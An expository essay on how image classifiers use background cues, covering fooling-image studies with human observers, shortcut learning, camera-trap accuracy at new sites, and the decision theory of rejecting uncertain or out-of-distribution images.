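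The choice of image matters as much as the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each class, all of which the network labelled with the same high confidence. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class, then showed those images to new groups with the network's label and three random ones. Agreement with the network was well above the 25% expected by chance for the images that looked most like their class, and significantly below it for those that looked least like it. For "tile roof", they report in their reply to the reviewers, replacing the image cut agreement from 75% to about 17%. The replacement should have made little difference if people and the network recognised tile roofs in the same way.

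They also found images on which agreement fell to chance or close to it. For patterns that fool networks trained on handwritten digits, people choosing from ten digits agreed with the network 10% to 14% of the time. They made new static patterns by adjusting random pixels until AlexNet or another network, ResNet-18, gave a confidence above 99%. People choosing among three of these patterns did no better than chance overall, and no single pattern scored reliably above chance. People had done better with Zhou and Firestone's static patterns, possibly because many of them contain a small object-like shape near the centre that people can find on close inspection.

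Firestone considered the new static patterns the most interesting part of the paper, but suggested that human eyes may be unable to pick up the details the networks use. This could explain the results for the static, but it can't explain those for the tile roofs, whose features are plainly visible.

In a final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 fooling images to which at least nine out of ten different networks gave the same label. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives shared features with the image. So the networks shared something that the people lacked, even though the people also had to choose from a list.

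### What a forced choice can reveal

Lepori and Firestone (2022) make the strongest case for forced choice in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, a paper on hearing. They argue that asking people to describe what they perceive is an insensitive test, because people perceive more than they report. For example, some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain can't describe a line in front of them, but answer correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical.

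Lepori and Firestone used distorted recordings that a speech-recognition program transcribes as ordinary English but that people reportedly hear as noise. When they asked people to write down the words after one hearing, only 0.6% of the transcriptions were correct. When people could replay the recordings, none were. In the main experiments, other groups of people had two options per question, so that guessing would be right half the time:

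| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Tell a recording from the same recording played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single recording contains speech | 62.2% |
| Pick the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Pick the last word, with options shown only after a single hearing | 69.8% |
| Pick the answer to a spoken sum such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

The sums are the most demanding test because mishearing one word usually makes the answer wrong. Someone who heard only "minus" could still do slightly better than chance by choosing the smaller number, so Lepori and Firestone looked separately at the questions where that strategy gives the wrong answer. People still got 67.8% of these right, which shows that they had understood more than the transcription test had detected.

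It is less clear how much they understood. If each person either knew the answer to a sum or guessed, a score of 64.6% would mean that they knew about 29% of the answers and guessed the rest. A forced choice is good at detecting even a little information, so a score above chance doesn't show that people had much. Similarly, ruling out a few labels by colour raises the score on the fooling images even if nobody recognises anything in them.

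The recordings contain a message, so a correct answer shows that the listener picked up something that was there. A fooling image labelled "robin" contains no robin, so agreement shows only that the person and the network both ranked the image as closer to a robin than to the alternatives. They may have used different features to do so.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that people recognised most of the fooling images. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. People have separate concepts for resembling a dog and being a dog, whereas a standard classifier must give the same output, "dog", for both. Putting people under the same restriction makes their answers equally ambiguous, but it does not show whether the network also contains information that distinguishes resembling a dog from being one. To find out, researchers would have to study the network's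 internal signals or let it decline to choose a label.

### People and networks on backgrounds alone

Fooling images have no ordinary scene to reason from. Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, ran a comparison closer to the empty pasture. They covered the objects in ImageNet photographs with black rectangles and asked people to name what was missing. Because few people know all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they merged them into 127 and recruited volunteers who were familiar with the merged list. The volunteers worked through 256 images, taking around two minutes over each to choose their five best answers. They also labelled images cropped to the object. The network was AlexNet, with a separate version trained on each kind of image:

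| Images | People, first answer | AlexNet, first answer | People, top five | AlexNet, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object blacked out | 18.4% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 73.8% |
| Cropped to the object | 81.3% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

A random pick from 127 labels would be right 0.8% of the time, so people got a good deal of information from the backgrounds. AlexNet's first answer was correct more than twice as often as theirs. When the object was visible, people were slightly more accurate than AlexNet. Zhu and colleagues conclude that people classify mainly by the object and that networks are much better at using the background.

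That conclusion is doubtful for ordinary classifiers, because the version of AlexNet that beat the volunteers had been trained on 289,031 photographs with the object blacked out. It could learn which scenes go with which ImageNet classes, and also how the size and position of the black rectangle relate to the class. The volunteers had no comparable practice. They may have paid attention to the backgrounds but not known what ImageNet's photographs of a given class tend to look like.

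A fairer comparison would use a network trained on whole photographs. Zhu and colleagues tested one on the blacked-out images, but only with the original 1,000 classes. It got 3.8% right, compared with 14.4% for the version trained on backgrounds. If the same ratio held for 127 classes, the ordinary network would score about 11%, lower than the volunteers' 18%. This extrapolation is crude, but it shows that the ranking could depend on how the network was trained.

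Stronger networks use backgrounds better than AlexNet does, so an ordinary classifier today might well outperform the volunteers. The volunteers had to name an object even though they could see it was missing. Their 18% score measures how well they could guess the missing object, not how often they would have named one if they had been allowed to answer "none".

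## Deciding whether the use of background is a defect or a reasonable inference

The volunteers who named blacked-out objects relied on the background because they had no other information, so it would be odd to call that a fault in their eyesight. Many researchers, however, treat the same behaviour in a classifier as a malfunction. Both views have good arguments, and which one applies depends on the task, the classifier's confidence in the label and where people use the system.

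### Why the best guess uses the background

Kitchens contain loaves of bread more often than they contain drums, so a view of a kitchen is evidence about the objects in it. Torralba's *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (2003) applies this regularity to computer vision, using simple visual statistics of a whole scene to predict which objects are likely to be there and at what size.

People also use background to recognise objects. *The role of context in object recognition* (Oliva and Torralba, 2007) reviews decades of experiments on this. In one, people recognised a loaf of bread more accurately after seeing a kitchen counter than after seeing an unsuitable scene. In another, the match between object and background affected people's answers even though each picture appeared for only 80 milliseconds. The review also includes a blurry street scene in which viewers see one blob as a car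 and another of the same shape, standing upright, as a pedestrian.

Context helps most when the object is hard to make out. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) tested people on low-resolution images and found that those who saw only an object's surroundings named it about as accurately as those who saw only the object.

Hollingworth and Henderson argued that context made people in the earlier experiments readier to give an answer that suited the scene, without improving their perception. Oliva and Torralba cite later experiments against this view but leave the question open. The dispute matters less for judging a classifier, because either way, people who are unsure what they saw let the scene influence their answer. This makes them right more often, as long as objects are in their usual places.

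When the object is missing or unclear, a classifier that must choose a label has to guess. It would be wrong more often if it ignored background cues such as grass than if it used them.

### How much a background cue is worth

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from horses, and photographs of the two are equally common. Grass lies behind 90% of the cows and 10% of the horses. If the classifier can make out nothing except the grass, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cow:

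P(cow | grass) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

A classifier that learned these proportions should therefore output 0.9 for "cow". If it labels every grassy photograph "cow" and every other photograph "horse", it will be right 90% of the time without ever looking at an animal. The table shows what happens to the same rule in places with different habits of grazing:

| Place | Cows on grass | Horses on grass | Correct probability of "cow" given grass | Accuracy of the learned rule |
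|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the training photographs came from | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| Both animals equally often on grass | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Habits reversed | 10% | 90% | 0.1 | 10% |

The classifier is identical in all three rows and outputs 0.9 for grass in each. Only the facts about cows, horses and grass differ.

The inference also depends on how common each animal is. If grass lies behind the same 90% of cows and 10% of horses, but there are nine horses for every cow, the probability that an animal on grass is a cow falls to 0.5.

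When the animal is visible, its appearance should count too. Grass makes a cow nine times as likely relative to a horse. Suppose a blurred shape is three times as likely to come from a horse as from a cow. Dividing nine by three leaves odds of 3 to 1 for a cow, or a probability of 0.75. A sensible classifier would then label some blurred horses "cow", and it would be right about three such photographs in four. If the view is clear and the shape is 99 times as likely to come from a horse, the odds become 9 to 99 and the probability of a cow drops to about 0.08. (This calculation assumes that cows look the same on grass as elsewhere, and that horses do too.)

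Like softmax outputs, all of these figures assume that the photograph contains one of the known classes.

### Why it can still be a defect

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) set out the opposing case in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test images from the same source as the training images but fails under other conditions. To demonstrate one, they trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the shapes by location, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the class.

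They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that staff placed in the corner of the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. Its predictions were reasonably good for the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly poor for new ones.

The hospital plays the same role here as the grass does for cows. Such a cue can be good evidence and still be useless to the person who asked the question. Someone who had to guess a patient's diagnosis from the hospital's name alone should use it, but the doctor who ordered the scan already knows which hospital it is and wants to find out about the lungs.

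Geirhos and colleagues also point out that a network may caption an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They accept that context influences people too, but cite studies in which people's answers suffered much less than networks' when the context was missing.

A difficulty for their argument is that whether something counts as a shortcut depends on what someone intended. As they acknowledge, the network could not have inferred from the training pictures that shape was supposed to matter and location was not, because both predicted the answer perfectly. The blame may therefore belong to whoever chose the pictures, but a user whose moons appear in a different corner still gets wrong labels.

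Researchers apply several standards when they call a correlation bad. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 65 papers and found that very few used the statistician's definition, under which a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held for new data, would be used by a person, or would harm anyone if used. Bell and Wang point out that a correlation without a causal link can still be useful. For example, the brightness of the night predicts the tide, because both depend on the moon. Showing that grass is not part of a cow is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is wrong to use grass as evidence of a cow.

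*Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images for background reliance, accepts that context sometimes helps but calls a cue harmful if it alone can trigger a class when the object is absent. *Spurious Features Everywhere* applies much the same test to ImageNet classifiers. This standard is sensible for a system that can decline to answer. Under forced choice, however, a classifier must assign a class even to a picture of an empty pasture. The standard would penalise it for using what it has learned about where animals live to answer "cow", even though any other answer would be just as false.

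### Four questions

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different situations as one. Four questions help to separate them:

- Could the system have stayed silent? If it had to name a class, a false label may have been the best answer available. If it could have left the label out, that excuse is gone.
- Does its confidence match how often the object is present in such scenes? Checking this requires photographs as they arrive in use, including the empty ones. A collection that people assembled by looking for sheep will make it seem that every field has sheep in it.
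- Does the background override a visible object? Grass may reasonably settle the label of a blurred shape, but it shouldn't settle the label of a horse in plain view.
- Does the correlation hold where people use the system? A cue that was worth 0.9 in the training photographs may be worth 0.5 or 0.1 elsewhere.

A system can do well on some of these and badly on others, and the remedies differ. For example, letting a classifier decline to label an image doesn't help when it confidently labels a horse as a cow.

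### Sheep in empty fields

The optics researcher Janelle Shane described mistakes by Microsoft Azure's image-labelling service in *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), an AI Weirdness blog post reprinted in Nautilus. The service, which returned a caption and a list of tags for each photograph, reported sheep on a green hillside that had none. It did the same for every similar landscape Shane showed it. It also tagged one wet, grey scene "rainbow".

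Forced choice can't excuse these answers, because the service could have listed the grass and the hills and left out the sheep. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the tags that a rival service, Clarifai, gave a photo of a cow in a pasture, with scores of 0.99 each for "cow", "pasture" and "grass". Because Clarifai was tagging the image rather than choosing one class, the scores did not have to add up to one, and a high score for "grass" did not lower the score for "cow". Clarifai could evidently leave an animal out, because its top five tags for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore but mistakenly omitted the cow.

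It is harder to say whether Azure's confidence was justified, since Shane gives no scores or counts. Tagging every such field with "sheep" would be reasonable only if nearly all the photographs of such fields that users sent in contained sheep, which seems unlikely. Shane was also looking for funny mistakes, so the examples don't show how often the service was wrong overall.

The service also mislabelled animals that were visible. It labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in people's arms as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or giraffes. In these photographs, it seems to have relied more on the setting than on the animal's appearance. But it also labelled sheep as flowers when someone had painted them orange, which changes only the animal, so the background wasn't its only weakness.

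Geirhos and colleagues used Azure's false sheep labels two years later as an example of shortcut learning. The classifiers in the later ImageNet-OOC1k tests also named objects that weren't in the images, but they had to give a label, so their errors are easier to defend than Azure's.

### The leopard-print sofa

In *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, Khurshudov (2015) gave a photograph of a spotted sofa to CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, which labelled it as a big cat. Khurshudov also tried commercial services, and Wolfram's ImageIdentify mislabelled the picture when it was turned on its side.

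The print is on the sofa itself, so it is not a background cue as defined here. But the problem is similar, because a cue that usually goes with one class outweighs clear evidence for another. Khurshudov argued that spots are an efficient way to recognise a leopard, because its outline changes with every pose. The pattern of the spots also helps to distinguish leopards from jaguars and cheetahs. If a collection contains images of 99 leopards and one spotted sofa, a rule that always answers "leopard" is wrong on only 1% of the images.

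CaffeNet had no reject option, but this hardly matters, because ImageNet includes a suitable class for sofas, "studio couch", which the network did not predict.

Whether the spots were a good cue depends on where the photographs come from. Leopard-print sofas are rare in most collections, so relying on spots reduces average accuracy only slightly. In a furniture shop's catalogue, it would be a bad rule because sofas would be filed under leopards. That would be a problem for the shop even if the error were human-like. It arguably is, since the network makes a single quick pass over the image, and a person who glimpsed the sofa for a tenth of a second might make the same mistake.

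One photograph is weak evidence, but later research supports the explanation. Geirhos and colleagues cite experiments in which networks relied strongly on texture and largely ignored an object's overall shape. They illustrate this with a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, which standard networks label as an elephant. Khurshudov expected that adding spotted sofas to the training set would correct the errors on sofas but not on the next oddly patterned object.

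### Camera traps at new sites

Camera traps are cameras that biologists fix in one place and that heat or movement sets off. Because the view hardly changes, a network can learn which animals usually appear in front of a particular bush. Beery and colleagues used this to test whether classifiers could recognise familiar species in front of unfamiliar backgrounds. They took 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, trained a network on images from ten of the sites, and tested it on images from the same ten on other days and from nine new sites:

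| What the network classified | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images, with "empty" as one of the classes | 20.8% | 41.1% |
| Whole images, empty ones left out | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Images cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The first row is the most relevant to reject options, because that network could answer "empty" and its error still doubled at new sites. A reject option helps little if the network has learned what "empty" looks like at only ten sites, or if its main difficulty is telling a bobcat from a cat.

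The animals were visible and their species were familiar, so the failure involved a correlation that did not hold at the new sites. The two groups of sites had a similar overall mix of species, so a change in the mix is an unlikely explanation. Training on more photographs from the familiar sites did not solve the problem. On cropped images, accuracy at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

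It is less clear how much of the loss was due to the background. Cropping reduced the gap between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, as one would expect if the background had been causing errors at the new sites. But cropping also roughly halved the error at familiar sites, where the background should have been helping, probably because the network no longer had to find a small animal in a large picture. The error at new sites was 140% higher than at familiar sites with cropping, and 115% higher without. The crops still contained a little background, and new sites also differ in lighting, camera and angle.

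Several later projects found similar drops in accuracy. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports that a model trained in the United States fell to 81.8% accuracy on Canadian images of the same species. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, cites a classifier that was 95.6% accurate at its training sites and 68.7% accurate at unseen ones.

The usual response has been to split the task. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using a general detector to find animals and then a classifier to identify the local species. The 2018 results had already supported this split, because detection carried over to new sites much better than classification did. Fergus describes this arrangement as standard today. The detector discards empty frames, so the classifier seldom has to name an animal in an empty scene, and the classifier receives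 only the crop around each detected animal. SpeciesNet, a widely used classifier, can also give a broader label, such as the genus or family, when it is uncertain.

Classifiers have improved at unfamiliar sites, though unevenly. Fergus tested three related classifiers on 1,850 British images from contributors whose photographs were not in the training archive, and each got about 90% right. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on pictures and names of organisms, at 546 cameras without adapting it to any of them. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at another 162, even though the model chose only among the species known to occur at each camera.

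Jeon and colleagues also found that a correlation can stop holding even when the camera stays in place, because vegetation grows, seasons change and animals migrate. They trained the model on each camera's past images and tested it on images from the next period. For a group of 20 cameras, simple retraining reduced average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, while a more careful method raised it to 82.2%. They attribute the difficulty to changes in both backgrounds and species, and to having very few pictures of some animals. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that a model needs testing at unseen sites before anyone relies on it, and Jeon and colleagues' results suggest that it also needs testing again later at the same site.

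### Answers that survive the loss of most pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks can stay accurate when 90 to 95% of an image's pixels are gone. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they repeatedly blanked whichever pixel contributed least to the network's confidence in its original answer, until 5% of the pixels remained. They compared these chosen pixels with random ones. The results for one network, ResNet18, were:

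| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Whole images | 95.2% |
| Whole images | Chosen 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Whole images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Chosen 5% of pixels | Chosen 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

Four people who looked at the chosen pixels named the right class 19% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, a network trained and tested on a chosen 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for a network of the same design on whole images. Many of the pixels that kept an ImageNet network confident lay outside the object, such as those on the plate and table for a pizza, or on bamboo for a giant panda.

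Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network finds strong evidence for a class where people see nothing meaningful. They stress that the patterns are statistically valid, because networks trained only on them do well on new test images. The CIFAR-10 networks do rather well by the standard of confidence, since they were slightly more confident on the chosen pixels than on whole images and were right about 95% of the time.

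However, the choice of pixels may itself reveal the answer. Carter and colleagues chose them to preserve a label that the network had already reached from the whole photograph. There are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to keep 51 pixels out of 1,024, so the positions of the pixels alone could indicate one class out of ten. Training a new network on chosen pixels does not rule this out, because the same procedure selected the pixels in the test images. When Carter and colleagues gave one ResNet18's chosen pixels to a second ResNet18 that had trained on whole images, it got only 25.8% right. They conclude that many different patterns can support the same label. The result also means that the chosen pixels are not simply the informative part of the photograph. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen pixels can preserve a label, but not that the network ignores the other pixels when it has them.

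The networks could not decline to choose a label, and with so few pixels left there was usually no recognisable object for the background to override. The remaining question is whether the patterns hold outside the benchmark. Carter and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that relying on a few pixels has a drawback. When they blanked a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing, ResNet18's accuracy fell by one point on ordinary images but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones. Training with missing pixels might help with damaged images for other reasons, though.

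Classifiers in the later ImageNet-OOC1k tests relied far more on objects than on scenes, so backgrounds probably influence classifiers less in ordinary use than one might infer from the plate and bamboo examples.

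## Setting the costs and deriving when to reject

The right rule for when a classifier should reject an image depends on what happens to the image afterwards, because rejecting it can do almost no harm or be almost as bad as mislabelling it.

### What happens to a rejected image

When a classifier rejects an image, a person often looks at it instead. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, give the examples of a diagnostic system that refers uncertain cases to a specialist and a fraud detector that sends ambiguous transactions for manual review. Other systems give a less specific answer or show their guesses with a warning. iNaturalist, a website and app where people post photographs of wild organisms and identify them together, has done both.

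In 2018, iNaturalist's vision model scored only species. *Vision Model Updates*, a staff post from June 2019, describes a replacement that could also suggest a genus, a family or a broader group. The new model pooled the photographs of species that the old one had left out for having too few, so it could at least recognise their genus or family. The site also adds up the scores of related species to find a broader group with a higher combined score, which iNaturalist's *new computer vision model* calls a common ancestor. If two spider species in the same genus score 0.4 each, the genus scores 0.8.

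Adding up the scores for cow and horse helps with the animal in fog that could be either, since "hoofed mammal" is right in both cases. It doesn't help with the empty pasture, where the two scores add up to 0.997 but "hoofed mammal" is still wrong because there is no animal in the image.

When the model's confidence is low, iNaturalist lists its guesses under a notice to that effect. In the forum thread *AI matching to background color instead of organism*, a user complained that the suggestions for a clear photograph of a mite on a white background were mostly aquatic invertebrates, which people often photograph against white. Another user replied that the notice should be believed, because the top suggestion may only be the least bad one. A third said that photographs of giraffes often bring up the oxpecker, a bird that perches on large mammals, even when there is no bird in the picture.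 These anecdotes don't show how often such errors happen.

A warning only works if people heed it. Sexton (2018), in *Overuse of AI suggestions*, complained that inexperienced users were blindly choosing the first suggestion and filling the database with wrong identifications. In a more recent thread, *Force computer vision to back off on the specificity of suggested IDs*, one user described non-specialists confirming each other's wrong identifications of sponges, which left specialists with thousands of records to correct. But users also complain about vague labels. Some dislike having their records moved back to a broad group, and one objected that the model now gave only a genus for common Caribbean species it had named correctly for about a decade.

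### Turning the outcomes into costs

To compare these complaints, we need to put them on one scale. We set the cost of a correct label to 0 and the cost of a wrong label on an in-distribution image to 1. If a specialist needs ten minutes to find and correct a wrong record and two minutes to check a rejected photograph, rejecting the photograph costs 0.2. The relative cost of rejecting is lower if wrong labels also do harm before anyone corrects them.

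Franc and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on reject options, add OOD images to the scale, which gives three more costs to choose:

- ε₁ is the cost of rejecting an in-distribution image.
- ε₂ is the cost of labelling an OOD image.
- ε₃ is the cost of rejecting an OOD image.

If a person checks every rejected image, ε₁ and ε₃ are both 0.2, because an empty pasture takes as long to check as a cow. If the system instead reports "no animal found" and nobody checks, ε₃ is 0 because the report is correct for an empty pasture. The report is wrong for a photograph of a cow, so ε₁ is the value of the lost record.

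Broader labels also need a cost. When iNaturalist compared its old and new models, it counted a suggestion as right if it named the organism's species or any group containing it. A model could score well by giving vague answers such as "spider", so the staff also looked at how specific the suggestions were. For South Africa, the new model gave nearly twice as many correct species suggestions and fewer wrong answers. The staff still preferred a broad but accurate identification to a wrong species, which amounts to giving a vague answer a cost above 0 but well below 1.

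### Chow's rule

The simplest case is a classifier that receives only in-distribution images. Chow (1957) worked out the best rule, now called Chow's rule, for machines that read printed characters on cheques and other documents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then analysed how errors fall as rejections rise.

Let P(k | x) be the probability that image x shows class k, given that it shows one of the known classes. If every wrong label costs 1, the label k has an expected cost of 1 − P(k | x). The cheapest label is therefore the most probable class, and its expected cost is the chance that it is wrong:

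r(x) = 1 − maxₖ P(k | x)

Rejecting an image has the same cost, ε₁, whichever class it shows, so the classifier should give its label if r(x) ≤ ε₁ and reject the image otherwise. With ε₁ = 0.2, it should label an image only when its most probable class has a probability of at least 0.8.

The animal in fog has r(x) = 0.5, so Chow's rule rejects it. The same reasoning applies when a broader label is available. If "hoofed mammal" is certain to be right and has a loss of 0.1 for its vagueness, it is better than rejecting the image, which has a loss of 0.2, or guessing "cow", which has an expected loss of 0.5.

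If the cost of rejecting is high enough, the classifier should never reject. With three classes, this is true for any cost above 2/3, because the most probable class always has a probability of at least 1/3, so r(x) can't exceed 2/3.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. The classifier has a chance ε₁ of mislabelling an image at the threshold. If lowering ε₁ from 0.20 to 0.19 makes the classifier reject another 100 images, it would have mislabelled about 19 or 20 of them. Adding up the errors from many such steps gives the total number of errors without anyone checking the labels.

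This derivation depends on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images.

Chow's rule fails in a different way on the empty pasture. The classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.855, so r(x) is about 0.145, and the rule accepts the label because this is below 0.2. More accurate probabilities for the three classes would not help, because the rule does not account for the chance that the picture shows none of them.

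*Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (Hjort, 1986) presents the theory for a system that reads symbols on maps. The theory includes a "doubt" decision that follows Chow's rule. Scanning sometimes produced marks that belonged to none of the classes, so Hjort added separate procedures to filter them out.

### Adding images that contain none of the classes

The two problems can also go into a single rule. Let q(x) be the probability that image x contains none of the known classes. The expected costs of the two choices are:

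- Labelling the image: (1 − q(x)) · r(x) + q(x) · ε₂
- Rejecting the image: (1 − q(x)) · ε₁ + q(x) · ε₃

The classifier should label the image if labelling costs no more than rejecting. Moving the ε₃ term across and dividing both sides by 1 − q(x) turns this condition into

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · q(x) / (1 − q(x)) ≤ ε₁

The fraction q(x) / (1 − q(x)) is the odds that the image is OOD. So the classifier should multiply these odds by the extra cost of labelling an OOD image, then add the chance of a wrong label. It should give a label if the total is at most the cost of rejecting an in-distribution image.

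Franc and colleagues prove that no other rule has a lower expected cost, assuming that labelling an OOD image costs more than rejecting it. Their version also covers classifiers for which some wrong labels are worse than others, in which case r(x) is the expected loss from the best label instead of its error chance. They write the odds as a product:

q(x) / (1 − q(x)) = π / (1 − π) · p_O(x) / p_I(x)

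Here π is the share of OOD images among those the classifier receives in use. The densities p_O(x) and p_I(x) measure how common images like x are among OOD and in-distribution images, so the ratio p_O(x)/p_I(x) is high when x is more typical of OOD images. If π is 0, the odds are 0 and only Chow's rule remains.

Narasimhan and colleagues reach an equivalent rule from a different starting point. They limit the share of all images that the system may reject and give a relative cost to accepting an OOD image. These choices determine two constants, c_in and c_out, and the best system accepts an image if

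(1 − c_in − c_out) · r(x) + c_out · p_O(x) / p_I(x) ≤ c_in

Dividing by 1 − c_in − c_out gives the rule of Franc and colleagues with the constants renamed. Setting c_out to 0 gives Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, r(x) drops out of the rule, and the system rejects images based only on how OOD they look.

### The decision about the pasture

For the empty pasture, the probability of "none" was 0.9649, so the odds are 0.9649 / 0.0351, or about 27.5. Let rejecting an in-distribution image cost 0.2, labelling an OOD image cost 1 and rejecting an OOD image cost 0. The left side of the rule is then 0.145 + 27.5, or about 27.6, far above 0.2, so the classifier should reject the image. The expected cost is 0.97 for the label "cow" and 0.007 for rejecting.

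A label would be worth giving only if the odds of "none" were at most 0.2 − 0.145 = 0.055, a probability of about 5%. Even if the classifier were certain which class was present, assuming one of its classes was, the limit would be odds of 0.2, a probability of one in six.

The 5% limit depends on the costs. With r(x) still at 0.145 and ε₁ at 0.2, other choices give:

| Cost of labelling an OOD image (ε₂) | Cost of rejecting an OOD image (ε₃) | Highest probability of "none" at which to answer "cow" |
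|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 5 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 35% |

None of these choices would justify labelling the pasture "cow". That label would be justified only if the extra cost of labelling an OOD image were below about 0.002, or one five-hundredth of the cost of calling a horse a cow. The decision is therefore not sensitive to the exact costs, which people will rarely agree on.

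The share of OOD images can matter more. Suppose the odds of 27.5 came from a collection in which half of the photographs contained no known class. If that share were 1%, the odds for the same photograph of a pasture would be 0.28, and the classifier should still reject it. At 0.1%, the odds would be about 0.03 and the left side of the rule would be 0.17, so answering "cow" would be the better choice.

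The full rule also rejects the animal in fog, because r(x) alone is 0.5. It gives the same output for both images, though they need different treatment because a person might be able to identify the animal, while the pasture has nothing to identify. A system that keeps r(x) and the odds as separate numbers could send the foggy photograph to a person and file the pasture as empty.

### Setting limits instead of costs

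Costs are hard to choose when the outcomes come in different units, such as a specialist's time and a patient's health. It may be easier to decide how many errors or rejections are tolerable.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) analyses two ways to decide when to reject, for in-distribution images alone. One sets a maximum selective risk and then maximises coverage. The other sets a minimum coverage and then minimises selective risk, which is close to an alternative Chow considered in 1957. In both cases the classifier still rejects images whose r(x) is above some threshold, and only the method of finding the threshold changes.

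Coverage counts only in-distribution images, so the 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues adds a second limit for mixtures that include OOD images. In one variant, the user sets a minimum coverage and a maximum share of the OOD images that the system may accept. For example, the system might have to accept at least 90% of the animal photographs and at most 10% of the empty scenes. The best system is the one with the lowest selective risk among those that meet both limits.

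The other variant uses precision and recall. Recall is another name for coverage here, and precision is the share of accepted images that contain a known class. Unlike the share of OOD images accepted, precision depends on π:

precision = (1 − π) · coverage / ((1 − π) · coverage + π · share of OOD images accepted)

A system that accepts 90% of animal photographs and 10% of empty scenes has a precision of 90% if the two are equally common. If nine photographs in ten are empty, as could happen when wind triggers the camera, precision falls to 50%, meaning half of the labels are on pictures with no animal. To restore 90% precision while still accepting 90% of the animal photographs, the system could accept only about 1% of the empty scenes. A limit on precision is therefore closer to what users of the labels care about, but setting one requires knowing π.

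Both variants have the same form of solution as the rule with costs. The system accepts an image if

r(x) + μ · p_O(x) / p_I(x) ≤ λ

and the limits determine the numbers μ and λ. (If many images fall exactly on the threshold, the system may have to accept a random share of them to meet the limits exactly.)

Franc and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data, requiring coverage of at least 70% and allowing at most 20% of OOD images to be accepted. A rule using only r(x) couldn't meet both limits at any threshold. A rule using only the density ratio met them with an error rate of 15.7% on accepted in-distribution images, and combining the density ratio with r(x) lowered that to 13.3%. The density-ratio rule and the combined rule both had an AUROC of 0.88, which doesn't measure whether accepted in-distribution images are labelled correctly.

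Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, mix the two approaches. The user sets a minimum coverage, and a number α between 0 and 1 that says how much accepted OOD images matter relative to wrong labels. The system then minimises

(1 − α) · selective risk + α · share of OOD images accepted

This version doesn't require knowing π, which is often unknown and may change over time. But it still requires p_O(x), and the 2024 paper proves that no method can reliably learn a nearly optimal rule from in-distribution images alone without assumptions about the data. Estimating the rule's terms therefore requires either such an assumption or some sample of the images the classifier will receive in use.

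### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, divide images by whether the classifier labels them correctly, not by whether they are in-distribution or OOD. For an image x, they take the ratio of how common similar images are among those labelled correctly to how common they are among those labelled wrongly. Rejecting images with a low ratio accepts the fewest wrong labels for any given share of correct labels rejected. A photo of an empty pasture counts as wrongly labelled.

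Their rule is a special case of the one with costs. If every wrong label costs 1 and every rejection costs a fixed amount, the inequality above reduces to rejecting an image when the total chance of a wrong label exceeds the cost of rejection. For the pasture, that chance is 0.97. The rule suits a system in which a person checks every rejected image, but not one in which labelling an empty scene is much worse, or much less serious, than confusing two animals. Heng and Soh concentrate on known classes in an unfamiliar style, so their experiments provide less evidence about scenes without the object.

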